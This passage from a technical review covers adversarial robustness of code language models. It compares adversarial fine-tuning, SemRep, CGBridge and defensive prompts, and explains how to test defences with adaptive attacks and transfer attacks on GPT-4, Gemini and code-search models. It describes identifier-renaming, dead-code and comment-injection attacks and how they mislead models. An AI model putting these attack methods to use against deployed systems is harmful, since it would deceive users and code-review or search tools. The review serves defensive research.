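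The table shows the share of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over the six base models. The problems come from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and the altered prompts mix all the kinds of change.

| Model | Original prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuned on original prompts | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Fine-tuned on altered prompts | 29.9% | 26.8% |

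Fine-tuning on altered prompts raised the score on altered prompts by 20.6 points, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 20.1. The alterations therefore added 0.5 points, less than one of the 161 test problems per model, and lowered the score on original prompts by 1.0 point. For DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six models, they lowered the score on altered prompts from 45.2% to 42.4% and the score on original prompts from 51.5% to 50.0%.

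Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning on altered prompts makes models more robust. They measure robustness by the relative drop, the share of its original score that a model loses on altered prompts. This drop averaged 78.2% for the base models, 12.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.2% after fine-tuning on altered prompts. But the relative drop also shrinks when a model gets worse on original prompts. The average gap between scores on original and altered prompts narrowed from 4.6 to 3.1 points, and about two-thirds of that change came from lower scores on original prompts.

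The relative drop can be misleading, as the results for StarCoderBase-1B show. Each column gives the percentage of problems the model solved after fine-tuning on one set of prompts.

| Test prompts | Original | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character changes | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
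| Word changes | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentence changes | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

Fine-tuning on word changes cut the relative drop in score under word changes from 13.6% to 3.5%. But the model solved fewer of the altered problems than after ordinary fine-tuning (16.5% against 18.4%), because its score on the original prompts had fallen even further. Training on all nine kinds of change was the only option that beat ordinary fine-tuning on each of these three altered tests. It gained 2.3 points on character changes and very little on the other two. On a test that mixed all the changes, it scored slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning (17.7% against 17.9%).

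Before fine-tuning, StarCoderBase-1B solved 15.3% of the original problems, but only 2.3% with character changes, 2.9% with word changes and 3.4% with sentence changes. A sentence change such as putting the request into the past tense should do much less harm than character changes that fill it with typing errors. The similar scores suggest that the altered prompts shared some other feature that lowered the base models' scores, such as a different layout. If so, the fine-tuned models mainly learned to handle that feature.

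Liu and colleagues recommend altering 50% to 70% of the training prompts. In that range, models lost less than 5% on original prompts, and the relative drop was up to 20 points smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning. Doubling the training set improved four of the six models further, but tripling it did not help most of them any more.

### Training a model to write the rewrites

*SEMREP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the model produce meaning-preserving rewrites rather than withstand them. The aim is better code editing, with robustness as a side benefit. Edits such as making a program faster or adding a feature require the model to know which behaviour must stay the same.

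SemRep trains a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward reinforces the good ones. Training has two stages:

1. The model receives a program and has to write a different one that does the same thing. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the new version, the reward is

$$\alpha\cdot\mathbb{1}[x' \text{ compiles}]+\beta\cdot\mathbb{1}[x' \text{ gives the same outputs as } x \text{ on the tests}]$$

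2. The model learns to carry out editing instructions, with an additional reward if the new program does what the instruction asked.

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. The training rejects exact copies because a model could otherwise get the full reward by returning its input. The training still accepts small changes, such as renaming a variable.

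After training, the model also works in two steps, first writing an equivalent version of the program and then editing that version. In one example, the instruction was to run several requests to language models in parallel. When a model edited the code directly, the edited program returned results as they arrived instead of in their original order. SemRep first moved the code that handles a single request into its own function, then made the requests run in parallel while preserving the order of the results.

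Li and colleagues applied SemRep to QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They compared the resulting model with the same model trained only on editing for the same number of iterations. To test robustness, they changed the syntax, layout and documentation of the code in EditBench, a set of real editing tasks. Consistency is the share of tasks whose pass-or-fail result stayed the same after the changes.

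| Model | Solved, original | Solved, altered | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, untrained | 50.93% | 47.22% | 76.85% |
| QwQ-32B, trained on editing only | 53.70% | 50.93% | 75.00% |
| o4-mini | 57.41% | 53.70% | 83.33% |
| SemRep | 57.41% | 53.70% | 88.89% |

The abstract reports a 6.7% gain in robustness over the trained baseline, but that number matches the relative gap to o4-mini, a commercial model. The gap to the baseline is larger, at 13.9 points. Training on editing alone did not improve consistency.

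SemRep's success rate still fell by 3.7 points, slightly more than the baseline's 2.8, but fewer of its individual results changed. If the original and altered scores come from the same runs, the baseline went from right to wrong on about 14% of all tasks and from wrong to right on about 11%, so most of the changes cancelled out. SemRep went from right to wrong on about 7% and from wrong to right on about 4%. By this estimate, SemRep halves the changes from right to wrong, which are the only ones that benefit an attacker.

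The size of this benefit is uncertain for two reasons. First, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some results would have changed even if the programs had not been altered. Repeated runs on the original tasks, like those in the study of coding agents, would show how many. Second, SemRep rewrites each program before editing it, which may remove some of the alterations. On original tasks, this extra step raised the baseline's success rate from 53.70% to 56.48% without training on rewrites. The robustness test doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra step.

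SemRep does not reward the model for finding rewrites that cause errors, so it is not adversarial training. It also relies on tests to check equivalence, so the model can change code that the tests never reach and still receive the full reward.

### Adding a program graph

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more dependent on names. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) give an example from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for code, in *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding*. The model correctly summarised a function as computing a final price from a ratio, but after they renamed `price` to `efg`, it described the function as retrieving a random parameter.

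CGBridge leaves the language model's weights unchanged and gives it information about the program's structure. A separate network reads a graph that combines the syntax tree, the order in which statements can run, and the flow of data between variables. Another network, the bridge, condenses the result into 32 vectors, which the language model receives before the instruction and the code. These two networks are first trained on about 270,000 graphs to represent programs, and the bridge is then trained on the task itself.

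To test robustness, Chen and colleagues replaced all function and variable names with random identifiers but left calls to external libraries unchanged. A language model rated the summaries from 0 to 4. The table includes LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, original / renamed | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, original / renamed |
|---|---|---|
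| No fine-tuning | 2.70 / 2.59 | 2.78 / 2.71 |
| LoRA | 2.85 / 2.36 | 2.83 / 2.40 |
| Graph written out as text | 2.66 / 1.90 | 2.96 / 2.13 |
| CGBridge | 3.18 / 3.13 | 3.23 / 3.22 |

LoRA slightly improved summaries of the original code, but it made summaries of renamed code worse than those from the models without fine-tuning. The loss from renaming grew from 4.1% to 17.2% on the smaller model and from 2.5% to 15.2% on the larger one. The training functions had descriptive names, so the models probably learned to base their summaries on those names. Ordinary fine-tuning helped with altered prompts in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, so its effect on robustness depends on what is changed in the input.

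CGBridge lost only 1.6% and 0.3%. The graph alone does not explain this, because putting the same kind of graph in the prompt as text gave the largest losses. Training may matter more than structure, since CGBridge trains 181 million weights for the task, compared with 18 million and 43 million for LoRA, and the version with the graph as text has no training.

CGBridge has no guarantee against renaming. Its graph nodes carry text from the program, including names, and the language model still reads the code itself. The test used random names, not names chosen to mislead.

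### Why min-max training is rare at this scale

Computing time is the most obvious obstacle to adversarial training. Chen and colleagues measured about 0.3 seconds per summary for the version of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven billion weights. At that speed, answering each of the 30,087 requests in the training set of Liu and colleagues once would take two and a half hours. An inner attack that tried 300 rewrites of each request would take about a month per pass through the data. Processing many requests at once would shorten both times, but the attack would still take 300 times as long. Even ordinary training at this scale strains research budgets. Li and colleagues chose models they could train on eight graphics processors, and Liu and colleagues used LoRA for their larger models to save memory.

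But the compute required cannot be the whole explanation. An attack that takes a single gradient step only doubles or triples the compute needed for training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 198 models, and training all six of their base models this way would take as much compute as 12 to 18 ordinary runs.

Generated answers raise a more basic difficulty. In defect detection, each program has one correct label, and the inner attack can use its gradient to find a rewrite that makes this label less likely. A request to write or edit code has many correct answers, so comparing the model's output with a single reference would count the others as errors. The reference may also have to change with the rewrite. If the rewrite renames `price` to `efg`, a model that continues the function has to use the new name.

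Running tests on the output avoids this problem, but then the min-max objective becomes

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim M_w(x')}\big[1-R(x',a)\big]\Big]$$

Here $M_w(x')$ is the distribution of the model's answers to the rewritten input, and $R$ is 1 if the answer $a$ passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The innermost average is the model's failure rate on one rewrite. The tests return only pass or fail, so they provide no gradient to guide the search for a harmful name. The attack has to estimate the failure rate by sampling answers, and with 20 answers, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points. The attack would need many more answers to tell a harmful rewrite from a harmless one whose sampled answers happened to fail more often. For a coding agent, each answer requires a complete run with dozens of steps.

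The remaining obstacle is that the companies behind GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 do not publish the models' weights. Outside researchers can test the models, but they cannot compute gradients through them or train them against an inner attack.

### Asking the model to undo the attack

Users of closed models can still change the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this defence in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* because retraining is expensive and the weights are closed. The models are now old, but the experiment shows the strengths and limits of prompting as a defence.

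Zhang and colleagues took adversarial examples that Srikant and colleagues' attack had produced against a small seq2seq model and, without adapting them, tested larger models on them. The task was to choose the correct name for a Python function from a list of 500. GPT-4 erred on 21% of the adversarial examples.

A handwritten prompt told the model to remove `if false` statements and print statements before naming the function. This lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4 to 14%. Zhang and colleagues then showed GPT-4 examples of original and attacked code and asked it to write the defensive prompt itself. One such prompt lowered the success rate to 4%. In one version, GPT-4 also received a list of the attack's possible edits, and the prompt it wrote covered added statements, replaced constants, and renamed variables, and told the model to preserve the program's logic.

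The model has to be able to carry out the instruction. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a cleaned version of one attacked function, GPT-4 removed every added statement, while the older GPT-3.5 left one in place. Renaming is harder to undo than the addition of dead code, because the program no longer contains the original name. A handwritten prompt that also asked the model to rename variables worked less well than the one that dealt only with added statements.

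All of these prompts rely on knowledge of how the attacker works, either from a description or from examples. The handwritten prompt names the exact statements the attack inserts. An attacker who knew this could hide dead code behind a condition that is always false but not obviously so, such as `if len(name) < 0`.

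## Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

An adaptive attack is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, such as one that gets around a defensive prompt. Good results against older attacks are weak evidence that a defence will withstand an adaptive one, because the defence's developers could tune it to the attacks they already knew.

Image researchers learned from a series of failures to test a defence with attacks designed against it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that others soon found errors or gaps in the evaluations of most proposed defences, and cites 17 works from 2016 to early 2019. Many defences failed against existing, unmodified attacks. Carlini and colleagues estimate that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one sets out to re-test earlier ones. They still counted adversarial training with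 a many-step inner attack among the strongest known defences.

They advise testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, except for small secrets that are easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. The attacker must make only the kinds of changes that the defence claims to cover. If inserting a loop misleads a model protected only against renaming, this shows a limit of the defence but doesn't refute its claim.

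### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that cause errors. Suppose `search` is the only new name that makes a model err. A gradient-based attack finds it because its gradient entry is 1.7, compared with 0.2 for `count` and −0.4 for `total`. Further training makes the model so confident about the original program that the computer rounds the probability of the correct answer to exactly 1. The loss and all three entries are now zero, so the attack has no basis for choosing a name, even though `search` may still make the model err.

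Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model trained against a one-step attack may learn gradients that point in unhelpful directions, and that testing it with the same attack would then overestimate its robustness. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same one-step search for words in training and testing, so their results may overestimate robustness in this way. For attacks that make one rewrite, trying every word would show whether they do. This would take about two hours for 100 programs at a thousand predictions a second.

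A check that takes less work is to compare gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones. On images, a gradient-based attack should nearly always do better, and if it doesn't, the defence is probably masking gradients. The comparison is harder to interpret for code, because gradients rank names only roughly even on an ordinary model. Comparing how much the defence lowers each attack's success rate is more informative. If it lowers a gradient-based attack's rate from 60% to 10% but a gradient-free attack's only from 60% to 50%, masking is the likely cause.

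Testers can also run a transfer attack, in which they make adversarial examples against the undefended model and try them on the defended one, without using the defended model's gradients. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) tests a fine-tuned code-search model this way, with one set of examples made against the model before fine-tuning and another made against a different model. If transferred examples cause errors that a direct attack missed, the direct attack was too weak. If they cause no such errors, that is little evidence that the defended model is robust, because the examples weren't designed against it.

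Some defences contain a step that has no useful gradient, such as a filter that replaces a suspicious name. Carlini and colleagues suggest running such a step normally when computing the prediction, but treating it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. This works when the step's output is close to its input, so it suits a filter that hides at most one variable better than a preprocessor that hides them all.

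### How many tries are enough

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=1\%$, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 1,300 | 99.9998% |

Bielik and Vechev used 20 attack attempts in training and 1,300 in testing. A model could look safe on 82% of programs after 20 attempts but on almost none after 1,300.

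Real attacks do not follow this formula exactly, partly because some programs are easier to attack than others. Suppose half of the programs have no harmful rewrite, and each random try on any of the rest succeeds with probability 2%. The average for a single try is still 1%, and 20 tries per program succeed on 16.6% of all programs, close to the 18.2% above. But 1,300 tries per program succeed on only 50%, because the remaining programs have no harmful rewrite to find.

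Tries on the same program can also depend on each other. A guided search uses earlier results to choose the next rewrite, which should make later tries more successful. *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack that misleads vulnerability detectors with comments and refines them over several rounds. The attack succeeded on more than half of the cases after about ten queries, and on around 90% or more after 30. Independent tries that reached 50% after ten would reach 87.5% after 30, which is close to the attack's results. Harder remaining cases may have offset the gain from refinement.

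The standard check is to raise the attack's budget until its success rate levels off. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and confirming that the success rate does not rise. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) reports a similar check for Strike, an attack that changes both structure and names. On an undefended CodeBERT model for clone detection, settings above the defaults barely raised the success rate, while the number of queries rose two- to fourfold in some cases. The default budget was therefore about right for that model, but a defended model would need its own check.

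When an attack's success rate levels off, its search has run out of useful options, but a different search may still find more. For example, when ALERT and MHM used the same pool of names, ALERT succeeded nearly twice as often.

A standard way to test an attack on an image model is to let it change the image without limit. The attack can then turn any picture plain grey, so the model's accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. This test doesn't work for code, because a program still does the same thing after any number of meaning-preserving rewrites, so a perfect model would stay correct. Testers of code models can instead run the attack on the undefended model, where it should succeed often.

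### What the attack has to aim at

Each kind of defence changes what counts as a success for the attacker, so the attack's objective has to change too. Consider a model that may abstain and answers only if its probability of abstaining is at most 50%. An attack compares two renamings:

| Renaming | Correct label | Abstain | Wrong label | Usual loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 90% | 5% | 3.00 | Abstains |
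| Second | 20% | 10% | 70% | 1.61 | Wrong answer |

An attack that maximises the usual loss picks the first renaming, which doesn't produce a wrong answer, even though the second would. If the attack instead maximises the abstention loss with $o=1$, the losses for the two renamings are 0.05 and 1.20, so it picks the second. A fair test needs this objective to find wrong answers and a separate one that raises the probability of abstaining, since an attacker may only want to stop the model from answering.

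Bielik and Vechev did not have to choose an attack objective because their test made 1,300 random attempts. Their results cover both wrong answers and answers lost to abstention. For any model that may abstain, Carlini and colleagues recommend showing how clean accuracy changes with the threshold for rejecting an input.

To defeat a defence that votes over random copies, such as ENBECOME, an attack has to lower the correct answer's share of the vote. A name that misleads the model on one copy may have no effect on the other 99. MHM and ALERT are both gradient-free, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks failed. They recommend first fixing the random choices, to check that the attack works at all, and then searching for inputs that cause errors across many random draws.

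*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* describes no attack designed against its own defence. It measures attack success on a set with one adversarial example per original program. If MHM, ALERT and CODA made these examples against the undefended model, the low success rates show only that such examples rarely fool the vote. An adaptive test would be feasible. Each vote takes about 2.05 seconds, including the time to generate the copies, so trying 300 candidates for one test program would take about ten minutes, and doing this for 100 test programs would take about 17 hours.

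The average success rate also understates the risk from an attacker who can use all three attacks. On defect detection, the average was 9.74%. If the three rates were measured on the same programs, at least one attack succeeds on between 11.7% of them (if the successes overlap completely) and 29.2% (if they don't overlap at all). Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an input as robust only if it withstands every attack.

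When a defence hides names, an attack has to change the program's structure. The dead-code attack by Yefet and colleagues varies only the name in the declaration it adds, so a fairer test would vary the number and position of the added declarations. With one to ten declarations and 20 possible positions for the block, a program has 200 versions, so a tester can try them all.

Results for Strike suggest that an attacker can often fool a model by changing only the structure of the code. Without its renaming step, Strike had an average success rate of 28.9% to 37.5% across three tasks, depending on the model, compared with 64.7% to 77.0% for the full attack. These models were undefended, and their input still included the names in any code that Strike inserted, so the rates may be quite different for a model with hidden names.

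A fair test of a filter that hides unusual variable names would search only among plausible names that the filter lets through, and would rename several variables at once. The 74.4% robustness figure for Yefet and colleagues' filter comes from an attack that did neither.

Certificates need testing as well, because a proof or its implementation can be wrong. The attack should stay inside the certified set, where a single success refutes the certificate. For ENBECOME, that means renaming no more identifiers than the certified radius allows. A failed attack would not fix the gaps in its proof.

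### New attacks on defended models

Retraining on adversarial examples can look effective if the test reuses old examples. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* reports an experiment that trained vulnerability-detection models further on Strike's examples, then tested them on a fixed set of successful Strike examples made from other programs. The retrained models classified 68.6% of these correctly on average. According to the paper, such results describe performance on the fixed sets, not robustness over the full test distribution. An attacker facing a retrained model would also search again for rewrites that mislead it.

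*XOXO* (2025), a study of attacks on coding assistants, repeated its guided renaming attack on three models after fine-tuning them with adversarial examples. The study first used the attack to make one example from each function in a defect-detection training set. If the attack failed, the study kept the version on which the model was least confident in the correct answer. It then added these examples to the original training data for fine-tuning.

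The success rates and query counts in the table come from the study. The robust accuracies are calculated from those success rates and the original models' clean accuracy of about 62%, assuming fine-tuning left clean accuracy unchanged.

| Model | Attack success, before / after | Average queries, before / after | Robust accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.18% / 99.35% | 259 / 57 | 4.2% / 0.4% |
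| GraphCodeBERT | 94.11% / 99.93% | 229 / 30 | 3.7% / 0.04% |
| CodeT5+ | 97.76% / 87.42% | 177 / 444 | 1.4% / 7.8% |

The assumption about clean accuracy hardly matters, because even if the fine-tuned models classified every unmodified function correctly, robust accuracy would be below 1% for the first two models and below 13% for CodeT5+.

The defence may not have made CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT weaker. The attack's success rates against them before fine-tuning are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 6 points. The increases after fine-tuning are roughly the same size, and *XOXO* mentions that they could be due to chance. For CodeT5+, the standard deviation was only 1.1 points, so the 10-point fall is probably real. The attack also needed 2.5 times as many queries, which would matter if a service limited how many an attacker could make.

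The defence has done better when other attacks were rerun on retrained models. When Zhang and colleagues ran MHM again on their two retrained networks, it succeeded only about half the time. The tasks and models differ, but part of the contrast may be because MHM is a weaker attack. On the undefended defect detectors in *XOXO*, MHM succeeded on 56% to 83% of functions, while the guided attack succeeded on 93% to 98%.

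All these methods train on examples made against an earlier version of the model, so the poor results in *XOXO* don't show that min-max training would also fail. Srikant and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since training against their strongest one-site attack more than halved its success rate. Their attacks all choose words by gradient, so it would be useful to also test the defence with a gradient-free search over the same rewrites.

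## Whether robustness to one attack carries over to others

The word "transfer" has two meanings in this literature. An adversarial example transfers if a program rewritten to mislead one model also misleads another, so an attacker may be able to use it without access to the target's weights. Robustness transfers if a model trained against one attack also resists a different one, which helps a defender who can't predict the attack. The two kinds of transfer need separate experiments, because evidence that models share a weakness does not show whether training removes it.

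### Examples made for a different model

Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that adversarial examples made for one of their two variable-misuse networks, GNN-FiLM and GGNN, fool the other, though they give no figures. A variable name that fooled a model in one program seldom worked in others. One exception was the unused line `int introsorter = 0;`, which made code2vec predict `sort` with 100% probability for several unrelated functions.

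Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, found the opposite for networks that write comments describing functions. For each identifier, their attack, ACCENT, considers the five names with the most similar embeddings and picks the one that lowers the comment's score most. It then renames up to two or three identifiers, preferring those with a large effect and a close relation to the program. In one example, renaming `remove` to `delete` and `index` to `index1` changed an accurate comment to "deletes a refresh from the specified name".

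Zhou and colleagues tested the adversarial examples made for each comment-writing network on four others and report that BLEU scores fell by about 50% on Java and 37% on Python. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a generated comment shares with a human-written one. The scores in their paper give average drops of 56% and 32% for examples with up to two renamings. Both averages exclude the effect on Rencos, a network that also retrieves similar functions from its training data and whose scores fell very little.

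The table, calculated from the same scores, gives the share of BLEU that each network lost, first on Java and then on Python. CSCG is a network trained to write both comments and code.

| Network | Random names | Names chosen against other networks | Names chosen against this network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 31% / 23% | 51% / 27% | 63% / 41% |
| Transformer | 39% / 22% | 53% / 30% | 70% / 43% |
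| CSCG | 44% / 24% | 62% / 32% | 79% / 61% |
| Graph network | not tested | 59% / 40% | 58% / 38% |
| Rencos | not tested | 1% / 4% | 8% / 7% |

For the first three networks, random names account for about 70% of the loss from transferred examples on Java and nearly 80% on Python. Much of the apparent transfer therefore comes from removing informative names, which hurts any network that relies on them. The examples made for Rencos support this, since they lowered its score on Java by only 8% but lowered the other four networks' scores by between 43% and 56%. The comparison with random names is rough because only about 30% of the randomly renamed programs were still valid code.

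Adversarial examples can also transfer from small models to much larger ones. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues took examples generated against a seq2seq model with 48 million weights and tried them on GPT-4 and other larger models. The attack changed up to five sites per function and succeeded against the small model on 44.8% of 1,000 Python functions. The same examples caused errors on 29.5% of the functions that GPT-3.5 had named correctly before the changes. The corresponding rates were 25.1% for Claude Instant, 23.0% for Claude 2 and 21.0% for GPT-4. CodeLlama's rate was 53.3%, but it had named only 90 of the 1,000 unmodified functions correctly.

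Ordinary instability in the model's answers may account for part of these rates. Adding a defensive instruction to the prompt made GPT-4 misname 8% of the unmodified functions it had previously named correctly. Testing random rewrites of the same functions would show how much the search for harmful rewrites adds to these rates.

*Vulnerable Code Search*, from August 2026, provides stronger evidence on newer models. Its attack renames identifiers in an irrelevant function so that a search engine ranks the function highly for a chosen query. Examples made using CodeT5+ (110 million weights) raised the similarity between query and code in about 99% of 10,000 Python cases, both on Nomic-embed-code (seven billion weights) and on the closed model Voyage-code-3.

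The effect on search results depends on how many functions the attacker controls. When attacked functions made up 10% of the candidates for each query, with about 50 functions competing for the same query, Voyage-code-3's mean reciprocal rank fell from 87.1 to 9.5. With one attacked function per query in a shared collection of 500, Nomic-embed-code's score fell from 81.2 to 66.8, but the right function nearly always stayed in the top five. Language models that read the candidates directly were also vulnerable. Replacing two irrelevant Python functions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 95% to 79%.

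### Why the findings on transfer differ

The attack method alone can't explain the conflict, because *Vulnerable Code Search* adapted Yefet and colleagues' attack and found that it transfers. Examples made for the search model OASIS raised similarity by 10.5 points on OASIS and by 10.8 to 16.2 points on three other models, on a scale where a perfect match scores 100.

The task probably matters more. Search models match the words in a query to the words in the code, so a name borrowed from the query raises the similarity in any of these models. The main attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* kept 90% of its effect on Nomic-embed-code when it used only resemblance to the query's words, without gradients. Comment generation also depends on the meaning of names. In the variable-misuse task, by contrast, the attack renames a variable that is neither the right answer nor the wrong one. A new name like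 `scsqbhj` has no meaning that two networks could both have learned, so its effect is more likely to depend on one network's weights.

The measures differ too. Yefet and colleagues count a success only when the answer changes, so a rewrite that lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 60% on a second network counts as a failure. BLEU and similarity scores register smaller effects, which makes transfer easier to detect.

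### Training on one attack and testing on another

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples from ALERT, CODA or CARROT and tested them on examples from all three. CARROT uses gradients to guide its search and, according to *Security of Language Models for Code*, allows meaning-preserving changes besides renaming. The table gives the average share of errors that fine-tuning removed.

| Fine-tuned on | CARROT's examples | ALERT's examples | CODA's examples |
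|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| ALERT | 47% | 59% | 58% |
| CODA | 62% | 66% | 74% |

The first two rows are estimates based on CODA's margins over CARROT and ALERT, assuming those margins are relative differences. If they are percentage points, the CARROT row becomes 52%, 38% and 25%, and the ALERT row becomes 29%, 54% and 47%. Either way, fine-tuning helped most against the attack that supplied the examples, but it also helped against the other two.

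Tian and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works better when the training and test examples come from the same attack partly because those examples resemble each other. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on examples from their attack, ALERT, improved robustness by 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT, but these figures are for robustness against ALERT itself and may not carry over to other attacks.

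A defence can also work without examples from any attack. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on original programs and on copies with random identifiers masked. On Java, the Transformer's BLEU score under the ACCENT attack was 13.2 after normal training, 18.1 after training on ACCENT's own examples and 40.1 after training with masks. Masking gave a higher score under attack than training on ACCENT's examples in nine of ten combinations of network and language. If the test reused examples made for the original networks, a new search against the defended networks might lower these scores.

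### Four steps away from the training attack

A test attack can differ from the training attack in four ways, which roughly increase in distance:

1. It makes more edits of the same kind.
2. It searches more thoroughly among the same edits.
3. It renames identifiers by a different method.
4. It uses a kind of rewrite that training did not include.

The next table shows results for some of these steps. The last three rows give the rise in similarity between a query and an irrelevant function, where a smaller rise is better.

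| Model | Trained against | Tested against | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | One step of a name search | Full search for a new name | 6.0% robust | 68.8% robust |
| code2vec | One step of a name search | Search for an added variable's name | 22.8% robust | 99.3% robust |
| seq2seq | Word search at a random site | Smoothed search for site and word | 30.3% attack success | 19.1% attack success |
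| CodeT5+ | Stored code-search examples | Similar stored examples | 39.9 points | 4.0 points |
| CodeT5+ | Stored code-search examples | Examples made for OASIS | 22.3 points | 4.4 points |
| CodeT5+ | Stored code-search examples | New search against the trained model | 39.9 points | 34.7 points |

Extra edits of the same kind do little harm to an adversarially trained model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained models against one edit, and the models kept most of their robustness gains against five.

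Adversarially trained models sometimes resist a more thorough search, and the training procedure seems to matter. In the code2vec and seq2seq experiments, the inner attack ran during training, and the models resisted stronger searches than those used in training. CodeT5+ instead trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples mixed with ordinary code-search data. It resisted stored examples, including those made for OASIS, but a new search found names that worked almost as well as before. Training CodeT5+ on adversarial examples alone limited the new search to a rise of 7.1 points, but the share of queries with the right function in the top five fell from 88.0% to 42.6%. *XOXO* also found little or no protection when it reran its attack on models fine-tuned on stored examples.

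Defenses usually give only partial protection against renaming methods they weren't trained on. SPACE and RoPGen, neither of which trains on MHM's or ALERT's examples, lowered both attacks' success rates without stopping them. Protection is also partial when the attacker's goal changes. Yefet and colleagues trained code2vec against an attack that accepts any wrong answer, then tested it against attacks that aim for a particular one. Robustness rose from 10.4% to 98.9% when the target was `mergeFrom`, but only from 82.8% to 85.1% when it was `clear`.

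The gains shrink most when the attacker uses a new kind of rewrite. Training Risse and Böhme's vulnerability detectors on one rewrite gave no average benefit against different ones. Code2vec's 99.3% robustness to dead code is consistent with this, because that attack searches only for a misleading name, and a model that has learned to discount such names should resist it.

Attacks that insert more substantial code are harder to defend against. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* tested its retrained models on stored examples, and those from CARROT and from its own code-inserting attack remained difficult in author identification and vulnerability prediction. The paper attributes the difficulty of its own attack to the wide variation in its examples, which arises because a language model fills in the inserted code.

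### Why ignoring names may not help against added statements

Training on renamed programs makes names unreliable evidence, so the model has to rely more on other features. Suppose a vulnerability detector averages two clues, the names and the statements, and raises an alarm if the result is above zero. Each clue ranges from −1 (suggests safe code) to 1 (suggests a flaw). Training against renaming then moves all the weight to the statements.

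In a flawed function, both clues start at 1. An attacker can change the name clue to −1 by renaming variables, or the statement clue to −0.5 by adding a pointless safety check.

| Detector | Unmodified | Renamed | Check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After training against renaming | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The trained detector withstands renaming, but when the attacker adds a check, it misses the flaw, which the original detector would have caught. Real networks use many more clues, and training may also lead them to better ones. But the renaming objective doesn't reward a model for ignoring useless statements.

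Training on mixed rewrites changes that objective. If $\Delta_1(x)$ contains the renamed versions of a program and $\Delta_2(x)$ the versions with added statements, the worst-case loss over both sets is

$$\max_{x'\in\Delta_1(x)\cup\Delta_2(x)}L(w,x',y)=\max\Big\{\max_{x'\in\Delta_1(x)}L(w,x',y),\;\max_{x'\in\Delta_2(x)}L(w,x',y)\Big\}$$

The model can achieve a low value of the objective only by handling both renamings and added statements. The objective still leaves out programs that combine the two, unless training includes them. It also leaves out every other kind of rewrite, such as converting a loop.

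The experiments mostly fit this account. Fine-tuning on CODA's examples, which combine structural changes with renaming, removed the largest average share of errors from all three attacks. Variety may not be the only cause, since CODA is also a more effective attack than ALERT and may produce more useful examples. Training on a mixture also partly protected Risse and Böhme's detectors against a held-out rewrite.

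### Experiments that are still missing

None of these experiments trains a model with a repeated inner attack on names alone and then runs a new search over structural changes alone. Such a test would show whether worst-case training against renaming carries over to a new kind of rewrite. Testing with CODA alone can't show this because CODA also renames variables, so a model may resist some of its examples just by discounting the new names.

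There is even less evidence for models that write code. *CodeFort* (2024), a study of robust training for such models, left out adversarial training because of the computation required. It estimates that CodeAttack, a search that needs only the model's outputs, would require at least 4,096 model runs for each training input of 4,096 tokens, a typical length. That estimate does not apply to adversarial training in which the attack takes a single gradient step.
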